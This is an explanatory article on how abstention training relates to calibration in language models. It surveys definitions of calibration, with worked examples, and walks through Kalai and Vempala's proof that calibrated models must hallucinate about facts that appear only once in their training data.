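# Abstention training, calibration and the objectives of language models

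## What are abstention and calibration, and why might they conflict?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models sometimes generate plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which means giving a response such as "I don't know" when the model is not sure enough to answer. Calibration is a separate property, which means that probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70 percent of the predictions given a 70 percent chance turn out to be correct. An influential theoretical result from 2024 has led some readers to believe that teaching a model to abstain must make it less calibrated, although one might expect the two properties to go together because both sound like forms of honesty about uncertainty.

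In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Abstaining, by saying "I don't know", would have been better each time. But a model that abstains on every question is useless, even though it never hallucinates, so anyone who measures abstention also has to look at coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

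### One distribution, two uses

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write D for the distribution. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

D(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

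The identity is simple, but it means that the same model can both predict and generate text. Given the start of someone else's text, the model can predict the next word. To generate a text, it draws a first word from the distribution, then a second word given the first, and so on until the text is complete.

Predicting what people write and generating true statements call for different things. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that, because of the restaurant's reviews, "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People write sentences like this all the time. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps alongside "salad", is working well whether or not the lunch took place, because the person typing is responsible for the sentence's truth. If a language model generates the sentence unprompted, it picks a person, a dish,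 a restaurant and a day that plausibly go together, but almost no such combination ever happened. The sentence is almost surely false, even though the probabilities that produced it may be excellent predictions.

### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy on a very large collection of text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gave to the text x that occurred. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what came next and large when it gave almost none. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace a statistical pressure towards hallucination to this stage.

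Everything after that is post-training, and it usually mixes several methods.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same cross-entropy loss on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the responses the developers want. The model can learn to abstain if some of these examples pair questions it cannot answer with the response "I don't know".

In preference optimisation, people, or another model used in their place, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these choices directly, while other methods use a second model that learns to predict them.

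In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a grader gives each a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of responses that earn more. The grader may be a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. The model no longer has to match the frequencies in a body of text. If one response earns the highest reward, the model does best by producing it every time.

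A developer can make a model abstain without post-training by attaching a confidence estimate to each answer and withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares this approach with abstention training. The threshold can be adjusted to suit the application, while a model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate. A threshold also leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so the concern that abstention damages them applies only to training.

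### Calibration, and how to score a forecast

The standard example of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day. He is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when he says 30 percent, and likewise for the other probabilities he uses. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability then follows the diagonal. A forecaster off the diagonal can still be useful because listeners can correct for him. If it rains on only 20 percent of his "30 percent" days, they can read 30 as 20.

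Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, as Dawid also pointed out. A forecaster who ignores the sky and gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is calibrated, but he doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

A model that answers questions is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be correct. This is correctness calibration, one of several meanings of calibration for a model that writes text.

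The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made standard in machine learning and which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes as the metric scientific publications commonly report. Sort the answers into groups (bins) by confidence. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. Then average these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

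ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example with nine classifications, each "cat", "dog" or "toad". With five bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty and the other three are as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
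| 40–60% | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 |
| 80–100% | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.0667 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104, which means that confidence and accuracy differ by about ten percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from the top bin, where the model was 87 percent confident but right only two-thirds of the time. The model was slightly underconfident in the middle bin, which adds to the ECE just as overconfidence does.

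ECE has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how the answers are binned. Sorting the same nine answers into ten bins raises the ECE to 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which side of a bin boundary one puts the answer given with exactly 70 percent confidence. Second, a model can have a low ECE without being good. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that calls every one a cat with 70 percent confidence. Its ECE is zero, but like the forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, it doesn't distinguish one case from another.

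A different kind of score catches him. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade weather forecasters that gave them no reason to shade their forecasts for the sake of the grade. His answer, in its modern form for yes-or-no events, is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the forecaster really believes the chance of rain is q. The score he should expect from stating p is

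q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

He cannot change the second term. The first is zero only when p = q, so his best policy is to state the probability he believes. When q = 0.7, his expected score is 0.21 if he reports 0.7 and 0.30 if he says rain is certain.

Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the score is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely should announce 100 percent, because his expected score is then 0.70, compared with 0.58 for reporting his true belief. Plain accuracy,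 which gives credit when the option rated most probable turns out right, is proper but not strictly proper. It scores forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent the same, so training or judging a model on accuracy alone does not reward it for distinguishing between them.

Brier tried his score on ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. His original scale runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42, more than twice as bad.

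The logarithmic score, −log p for the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that minimising it amounts to the classical method of maximum likelihood. The score is also the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. Suppose that "sandwich" follows "tuna" 60 percent of the time in a collection of text and "salad" follows it the other 40 percent. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards honest probabilities, just as Brier's rule pushes a forecaster towards them. But the model is forecasting the next word, not whether what the text says is true.

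### The disputed claim

Kalai and Vempala's main theorem gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates about certain kinds of fact. They add that hallucination is not inevitable, and that their result is consistent with the growing use of post-training methods that reduce hallucination "at the cost of reducing calibration as well". They repeat the point below a well-known plot of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, where they say their model suggests this loss of calibration.

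Their phrase is about post-training in general, and the link to abstention comes from the later work. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They then observe that, by their theorem, models which make no errors "must not be calibrated". Together, these points seem to imply that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining, but lose calibration as a result.

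*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration but explains it differently. According to the paper, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) and RLHF make them less so even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes this to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On this account, training that discourages abstention harms calibration, which is nearly the opposite of the disputed claim.

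So the claim needs taking apart, into three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether abstention and calibration must conflict is a question of proof, and the answer depends heavily on how calibration is defined. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns distributional calibration, which compares how often a model generates statements with how often they occur in the language it learned from. The GPT-4 plot shows correctness calibration on a multiple-choice test, a difference Kalai and Vempala note in the caption. A proof about one kind of calibration does not automatically apply to the other.

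Only measurement can show whether abstention training worsens calibration in practice. Comparing a model before and after post-training is not enough, because post-training changes many things at once. It may teach the model to abstain, but it also teaches it to follow instructions, please human raters and guess on tests that penalize blank answers. To attribute a loss of calibration to abstention training, one would want to compare models that differ almost only in that training.

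If abstention training does harm calibration, how much that matters depends on which kind of calibration is lost and who was relying on it. A model that no longer makes up what someone had for lunch matches how people write slightly less well. That makes it less useful for a phone keyboard, but it doesn't harm somebody who asks a chatbot what Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday. A loss of correctness calibration would be more serious, because users could no longer take a stated 90 percent at face value. It would also make abstention less reliable, since a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy will decline questions it could have answered and answer ones it should have declined.

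## What does it mean for a model that writes text to be calibrated?

A weather forecaster is easy to check because each forecast is one number that can be compared with the actual weather. For a model that writes text, several numbers could serve as the forecast: the probability it gives each next word, the probability it gives a whole response, the share of its responses that agree when it is asked the same question many times, or a confidence it states in its response, such as "I'm 80% sure".

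Researchers also differ in what they compare these numbers with. Some compare them with a body of text, and call a model calibrated if it generates words or statements about as often as people write them. Others compare them with the truth, and call a model calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. A model can meet one definition and not the other, because people write many false things and never write down most true ones.

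### Next words and multiple-choice letters

A model has next-token calibration if the probabilities it gives to tokens match how often those tokens come next in real text. For example, across all the places where it gives some token a 30 percent chance, that token should come next about 30 percent of the time. Researchers measure this by running the model on text held back from its training and comparing its probabilities with the tokens that followed, without checking whether the text is true.

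Kalai and Vempala use the trigram model, an old kind of language model, to show how little calibration guarantees. It predicts each word from the previous two alone, using counts of which words followed that pair in its training text. These counts make it calibrated almost automatically, but it mostly writes gibberish because it ignores everything further back. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, half the prompts read "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other half begin with "He" instead. The trigram model uses only "out of", so it gives "her" and "his" a 50 percent chance each. Each word does come next half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but half of its sentences have the wrong pronoun.

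A model's errors build up over long texts because it is trained to predict each token after real text but generates each new token after tokens it produced itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a definition of calibration that can detect this. Under this definition, a model is calibrated if its entropy (the average of −log p̂ over text it generates) equals its log loss (the same average over real text). Earlier work had found that a model's entropy per token matches its log loss at first and then rises as the text gets longer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that Cao, Valiant and Liang found errors build up at essentially the same rate in models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

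Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because the whole answer is one token, the letter. The model is still only predicting a token, but the probability it gives to, say, "C" is compared with the answer key rather than with text. The GPT-4 plot shows this kind of calibration. Calibration to text and calibration to truth coincide here because, in a book that prints the right letter after every question, predicting the next token is the same task as predicting the right answer.

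Multiple-choice tests of calibration leave out most of what writing involves, because the test supplies the possible answers and the model only chooses among them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that even these results depend on choices such as which tokens count as the answer. The problem is much worse with free text, where the model's probability for a single answer is spread over many strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

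### Comparing statements with a body of text

Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem of phrasing by counting statements instead of tokens. They assume that each document contains at most one factoid, an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false, such as what someone had for lunch. Let p(y) be the share of real documents that contain factoid y, and g(y) the share of the model's documents that do.

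Calibration does not require g to equal p. It is enough for g to be a coarsening of p, a blurred version in which factoids in the same group share their probability equally. Divide the factoids into groups, and give each one the average probability of its group:

p^Π(y) = p(B) / |B|, for every factoid y in group B

Here Π is the division of factoids into groups, and |B| is the number of factoids in group B. The model is distributionally calibrated if g = p^Π for some division Π.

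A made-up world of four factoids shows what the definition allows. The first three are true, and the fourth is false and never appears in real text.

| Factoid | Real text (p) | Model 1 (g) | Model 2 (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B, true | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, true | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D, false | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, even though one in ten of its statements is false. It gives C and D a 10 percent chance each, and their average frequency in real text is 10 percent.

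To measure how far a model falls short, put factoids with the same g into one group, average p within each group, and take the total variation distance between the result and g:

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p^Π(y) − g(y)|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes. Model 2 never states a falsehood, because it repeats factoid A every time. But its groups are A alone, with a p of 0.4, and the other three, with an average p of 0.2, which makes its miscalibration high, at ½ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6.

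A real model rarely gives two factoids exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala sort them into bins that each hold about the same share of the model's output. As with ECE, Mis depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it is the distance between the model's distribution and a uniform one, whatever the real text looks like.

The definition is lenient enough that a model that picks uniformly among all factoids, true and false, counts as calibrated, much like the forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. It is also hard to apply, because finding g(y) requires adding up the probabilities of every way of phrasing y, which Kalai and Vempala say is intractable for many models. They suggest testing calibration on synthetic data, where each fact has one standard wording.

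Kalai and colleagues (2025) replace Mis with a much weaker quantity, δ, that an auditor can estimate easily. Let E be the set of plausible errors and |E| their number. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where p̂(A) is the share of the model's own texts that fall in A and p(A) is the share of real texts that do. The auditor samples some of each and counts. If 90 percent of the generated texts and 80 percent of the real ones are above the threshold, δ is 0.1.

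The authors explain the difference with Dawid's weather forecaster. The weakest requirement is that the forecaster's average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter check compares the two only on days when the forecast was above some threshold, and Dawid's own standard covers every value the forecaster might state. δ is measured at a single threshold, so it is weaker than ECE, which covers the whole range. In the 2026 version of their paper, the authors call δ a weak form of calibration.

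A model can have a δ of zero and still be wrong almost every time. Suppose a model that never abstains knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It will be wrong 364 times out of 365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, is below it. Both shares are therefore zero, and so is δ.

A model can be calibrated to a distribution that someone specifies, rather than one taken from existing text. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, call a generative model miscalibrated when, for example, the fraction of its outputs in some class differs from a desired value. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the prompt specifies the distribution, and the model's samples often don't follow it. According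 to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60 percent of the time when someone asks for a random number between 1 and 10. A random number is neither true nor false, so calibration against the truth does not apply to it. Hu and colleagues also describe models that, when told a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, can repeat the figure correctly but do not produce "heads" with that probability.

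### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic calibration brings the truth back in without asking the model to report its confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define it with a collapsing function, B, which sorts responses into classes. For factual questions, responses that mean the same thing go into the same class, so the three sentences about Paris count as one answer. The probability of class k is the total probability of all the responses in it:

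π(k) = Σ p̂(z | x), over all responses z to question x with B(x, z) = k

The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated if its most likely answer is right for 70 percent of the questions where that confidence is 70 percent.

The researchers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate π by sampling. They take up to 10,000 questions from a dataset, put five example questions with answers in the prompt, and draw 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final answer. For trivia, a second language model shortens each response and groups equivalent ones, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". If 35 of the 50 responses fall into the largest class, the semantic confidence is 70 percent. The researchers then compute SmoothECE, a version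 of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence values to avoid hard boundaries between bins.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the term B-calibration for any choice of the function B, which doesn't have to group answers by meaning. If B maps each multiple-choice answer to its letter, for example, the result is multiple-choice calibration. A model may be calibrated for one choice of B and not for another.

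Formally, calibration is measured against the reference answers in a dataset, which is the same as measuring it against the truth only if those answers are true. As with the exam book, the model may do well simply because the text it learned from usually gives the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions. If most people who write about a question get it wrong, a model that has learned from them may give the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50.

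Semantic calibration also concerns the most common answer, which is not always the one a user receives. Suppose that 70 percent of the samples agree on each question in a set, and that the most common answer is right for 70 percent of the questions. A user who asks each question once gets the most common answer 70 percent of the time, so the user gets a correct answer this way 49 percent of the time. A less common answer may be right on the 30 percent of questions where the most common answer is wrong, but the user gets a less common answer only 30 percent of the time, so this adds at most 9 percentage points. The user therefore gets a correct answer between 49 and 58 percent of the time, even though the model is perfectly calibrated at 70 percent.

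A good model can also score poorly on this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but many samples disagreed with it. By this definition, those models were underconfident. Another drawback is that a product that measured confidence this way would have to generate dozens of responses to every question.

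### Stated confidence

Users see one response, which may state the model's confidence, but not the token probabilities or the other 49 samples. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. If the model gives a number, ECE and the Brier score apply directly. If it writes "I'm fairly sure", someone first has to decide what probability the phrase stands for.

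Stated confidence is attractive mainly because one can ask for it on almost any task. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* warns that the results vary with the wording of the prompt. They also depend on both how well a model tracks its uncertainty internally and how well it expresses that uncertainty, and a model may do the first well and the second badly. Well-calibrated token probabilities are therefore little evidence of well-calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Numerical confidence can also sound strange in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

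Papers on confidence often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. A model that states 99 percent for every correct answer and 98 percent for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, and a user who withholds its answers below 99 percent will never see a mistake. But the model is badly calibrated at 98 percent, because none of the answers with that confidence are correct.

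### Behavioural calibration

Instead of asking what the model says about its confidence, one can look at when it chooses to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 50 percent a mistake costs 1 point, and at 90 percent it costs 9. A model with probability q of being right can expect to score

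q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A model is behaviourally calibrated if it follows this rule at every threshold, answering when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. (The paper's one-sentence definition has the inequality backwards, but the calculation makes the intended rule clear.)

The auditor only has to mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, then compare the results across thresholds. The auditor doesn't need to extract a probability or add up the probabilities of different phrasings.

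Checking a single threshold is not enough for the audit, however. Suppose that with t at 70 percent, a model answers 50 questions on which it has a 95 percent chance of being right and another 50 on which it has a 55 percent chance. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent, which is above the threshold, but it should have declined the second 50. An overcautious model that answers only the easiest questions would also score above the threshold. Comparing thresholds gives a better test, because a calibrated model should be right on 70 to 80 percent of the questions that it answers at 70 percent but declines at 80 percent.

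The test also depends on a threshold, which users rarely specify in their prompts, as the authors acknowledge in the 2026 version. Without one, a model has to judge how serious a mistake would be, and two models with the same knowledge could reasonably abstain on different questions.

Hu and colleagues extend the same idea to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent has to judge whether it can do a sum unaided or needs a calculator, and whether to act or ask a person first. They call an agent miscalibrated if its estimate of its own competence doesn't match how often it succeeds.

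### Answers with many claims

So far each response has contained one answer. But a biography may contain 20 claims, 17 of them true, and neither "right" nor "wrong" describes it well. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

The usual alternative is to split the response. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a long answer as a list of atomic claims that can be checked separately, such as a claim about where someone was born. The model gives each claim cᵢ a confidence pᵢ, and a checker assigns it a label zᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the model is calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true. *LoVeC* (2025) describes the same kind of comparison for both whole sentences and single claims.

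Even if each claim in an answer is calibrated, a reader cannot tell from the individual confidence levels how likely the whole answer is to be true. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with 95 percent confidence, one of them will be false on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In practice, errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of the claims wrong.

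The score also depends on how one divides the text into claims, since "born in Lyon in 1931" could be one claim or two. Someone also has to check every claim. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o for this, so its measure of truth is another model's judgement.

That paper aims instead for a guarantee about the factuality of the answer to each prompt. Conformal methods of this kind use a set of answers with checked claims to choose a cut-off score, then remove claims that score below it. The score has to rank claims sensibly, but it need not be a probability. Readers get some assurance about the claims that remain, but they can't tell which of those is least likely to be true. The guarantee also requires a lot of labelled data. The researchers generated 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies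 and landmarks.

Both approaches can reward a model for writing less. A one-sentence biography that gives only the person's profession may be perfectly calibrated and contain no errors, but it leaves out most of what a biography should include. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition of calibration for open-ended text.

### One model under every definition

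Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended factual questions. On every question, 70 percent of its sampled answers agree, and the most common answer is right on 70 of the 100 questions. The model gives the user the most common answer and adds that it is 95 percent sure. When the prompt tells it to answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure, it still answers every question.

| Definition | The model's side | Compared with | Does this model meet it? |
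|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Probability of the next token | Next token in real text | Unknown |
| Multiple-choice | Probability of a letter | Answer key | Does not apply |
| Distributional (Mis) | How often it generates each statement | How often the statement occurs in real text | Unknown |
| Single-threshold (δ) | Share of its texts above one probability | Share of real texts above it | Unknown |
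| Semantic | Share of samples that agree: 70% | Correct answers: 70% | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 95% | Correct answers: 70% | No |
| Behavioural, at 90% | Answers everything | Chance of being right: 70% | No |
| Claim by claim | 95% for each one-claim answer | True claims: 70% | No |

Semantic calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero. But the agreement is the same on every question, so it can't be used to tell which 30 answers are wrong.

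A model that states 95 percent confidence in every answer but is right 70 percent of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.27, compared with 0.21 if it had stated 70 percent each time. A developer could correct the overconfidence by making the model write "70%" instead of "95%", without changing any of its answers.

At the 90 percent threshold, the model loses 9 points for each mistake, so it scores 70 − 270 = −200, while a model that abstained on everything would score 0. At a 50 percent threshold, the model would be correct to answer every question, because it would have a 70 percent chance on each and would score 70 − 30 = 40.

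We can't tell from the description how the model compares with text, because that depends on what people write. People may often get these questions wrong, with 70 percent of writers giving the same answer as the model on each one, including the 30 where that answer is false. If the model's other answers also match theirs, it has perfect distributional calibration on these questions. But if writers almost always give the right answer, the model reproduces their text badly. Its accuracy and confidence are the same in both cases.

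### Which standard should a generative model meet?

Matching text makes most sense where there is no single true answer. A phone keyboard should suggest the words people use, and a request for a story has countless good responses. Hu and colleagues worry about models that reduce this range to a few clichés. They cite models that answer survey questions on politics and morality with almost no variation, as if everyone agreed. They also warn that narrow output could end up in the training data of later models and make those narrower too. Stated confidence and abstention would not reveal such a problem. (Hu and colleagues also use the word "distributional" for this loss of variety, a broader sense than Kalai and Vempala's.)

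Kalai and Vempala also use their definition because a model can be calibrated without knowing every fact, while a perfectly accurate predictor may be impossible to learn. It is therefore fair to expect distributional calibration of a base model, but this doesn't make it a goal for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues reject that goal in their 2026 paper, writing that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

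Token probabilities and semantic confidence are most useful to people who work on models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction, and that systems with access to them can use them to withhold doubtful answers. For free text, semantic confidence can show that a model's answers carry usable information about its errors, even if the model never expresses that information to the user.

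For people who rely on the answers, the same paper argues that stated confidence and behaviour matter most, because users and other programs see only the text. A stated probability can serve people with different stakes. A 70 percent chance of being right may be enough for someone who wants to know what an acronym stands for, but it should not be enough for someone checking the capacity of a lift. An abstention doesn't show whether the answer withheld had a 60 percent chance of being right or no chance. But writing "60%" helps little if the model then acts on its answer anyway, and only a test of behaviour would detect that.

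Hu and colleagues consider the objection that some users would rather not see uncertainty, because they like direct answers and often just want the best guess. They reply that how to show uncertainty is a design decision, and that designers can only make it well if the model has a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. That seems right. A chatbot can give a plain answer when it is 95 percent confident and look something up when it is 60 percent confident, but only if its estimates reliably distinguish the two cases.

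Hu and colleagues also argue that researchers should treat all these failures as one problem, and ask in each case what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. Critics might say that the failures have different causes and need different fixes, such as document search for hallucination and a higher sampling temperature for lack of variety. Hu and colleagues call such fixes patches that don't correct how the model represents its own uncertainty.

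Different answers to this question can conflict. In the world of four factoids, Model 1 was perfectly calibrated to the text but stated a falsehood one time in ten, while Model 2 was always right but had a miscalibration of 0.6. Making Model 2 better calibrated to the text could mean teaching it to state factoid D. A model that people consult about facts is better judged by whether its answers are right as often as its stated confidence and its choice to answer lead people to expect.

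## Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

In the world of four factoids, Model 1 was calibrated and stated a falsehood one time in ten, but calibration did not require it to. A model that gave A, B and C their real frequencies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would also have been calibrated, and it would never have been wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that the same holds for real models. A base model whose distribution exactly matched error-free text would make no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impractically large amount of data. If calibrated models have to state falsehoods, the reason must be what their training data leave out. Kalai and Vempala found a way to measure how much is missing, and proved that almost everything a calibrated model states in place of the missing facts is false.

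### How often something new turns up

Suppose a model learns from a million documents, each of which truthfully reports who ate what at one lunch, where and when. Of these documents, 400,000 report a lunch that no other document reports. The other 600,000 cover 100,000 lunches, each several times. How likely is it that the next document from the same source will report a lunch that is not in the collection?

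The answer is about 40 percent, the share of documents whose lunch appears only once. Statisticians call this rule the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

This works because the next document and the million already in the pile are all independent draws from the same source. If we add it to the pile, it is no more likely than any other document to report a unique lunch. The chance that its lunch is new therefore equals the chance that a document picked at random from the million and one reports a lunch found in no other. That chance is the expected share of one-off lunches in the larger pile, which is almost the same as in the original million.

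The estimate is also reliable for a single collection of n documents. It falls within 3√(ln 400 / n) of the true value with 99 percent probability, whatever the frequencies of the facts. For a million documents, that margin is about 0.7 percentage points.

Kalai and Vempala define a monofact as a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate as the share of training documents that contain one. Facts can appear only once even in a collection that covers most of the web, because developers remove duplicates and many pages, such as the minutes of public meetings, record unremarkable things that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

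### Why the gap fills with falsehoods

Suppose a model is distributionally calibrated to this source and its training data contains 500,000 different lunches. Suppose also that about a trillion other lunches are plausible, and ten million of those took place.

A calibrated model has to give these unseen lunches about 40 percent of its output. It divides lunches into groups and splits each group's real frequency equally among the members, so a group that contains only unseen lunches gets exactly its real frequency. Probability can move between seen and unseen lunches only when a group mixes them, and it moves far more easily to the unseen ones. If the model puts every lunch in a single group, nearly all its probability goes to unseen lunches, because there are so many of them. In the other direction, each seen lunch can gain no more than the average real frequency of the unseen lunches in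 its group. If a trillion unseen lunches share 40 percent, half a million seen ones can gain only about 0.00002 percentage points in total.

Almost all of that 40 percent goes to lunches that never happened. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the unseen lunches that took place from those that did not, so each has a one in 100,000 chance of being true, however the model spreads its probability among them. Kalai and Vempala make this precise by reversing the order of events. They imagine drawing the training data and fixing the model first, then choosing the true facts from the possibilities that the data leave open, so the model can't favour the true ones.

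A slightly miscalibrated model can give the unseen lunches less probability than a calibrated model would. The difference can be at most the miscalibration Mis, because Mis is a total variation distance. With a Mis of 0.1, the model must still give them at least about 30 percent.

Putting these steps together gives the theorem. For any method of training, with at least 99 percent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − Mis − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

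The last two terms allow for bad luck. The argument about unseen lunches concerns averages. Kalai and Vempala apply it to a single model using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, and this step produces the large factor of 300. The term 7/√n covers the error in the Good-Turing estimate. In the example, there is one fact for every 100,000 falsehoods, so the first term is 0.003, and the second is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at least 39 percent of the time. If Mis is 0.1, the minimum falls to 29 percent, and if Mis is 0.39 or more, the theorem gives no minimum above zero.

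Models that never hallucinate are still possible. For example, a model that recites training documents at random makes no errors if the documents contain none. But it assigns zero probability to unseen lunches, which make up 40 percent of new text, so its Mis is at least about 0.4.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem describes an idealised world, and some of the idealisations matter more than others.

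- The facts are arbitrary, which means that no rule allows a model to work out new ones from those it has seen. What someone had for lunch is arbitrary, while 572 < 120,523 is not.
- Each document contains at most one such fact.
- The training data contain no errors. The documents are also independent draws from a source that never changes.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. There are many more lunches that a given person did not have last Tuesday than lunches that the person did have.
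- The facts are regular. After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and every unseen statement has the same expected frequency in real text.

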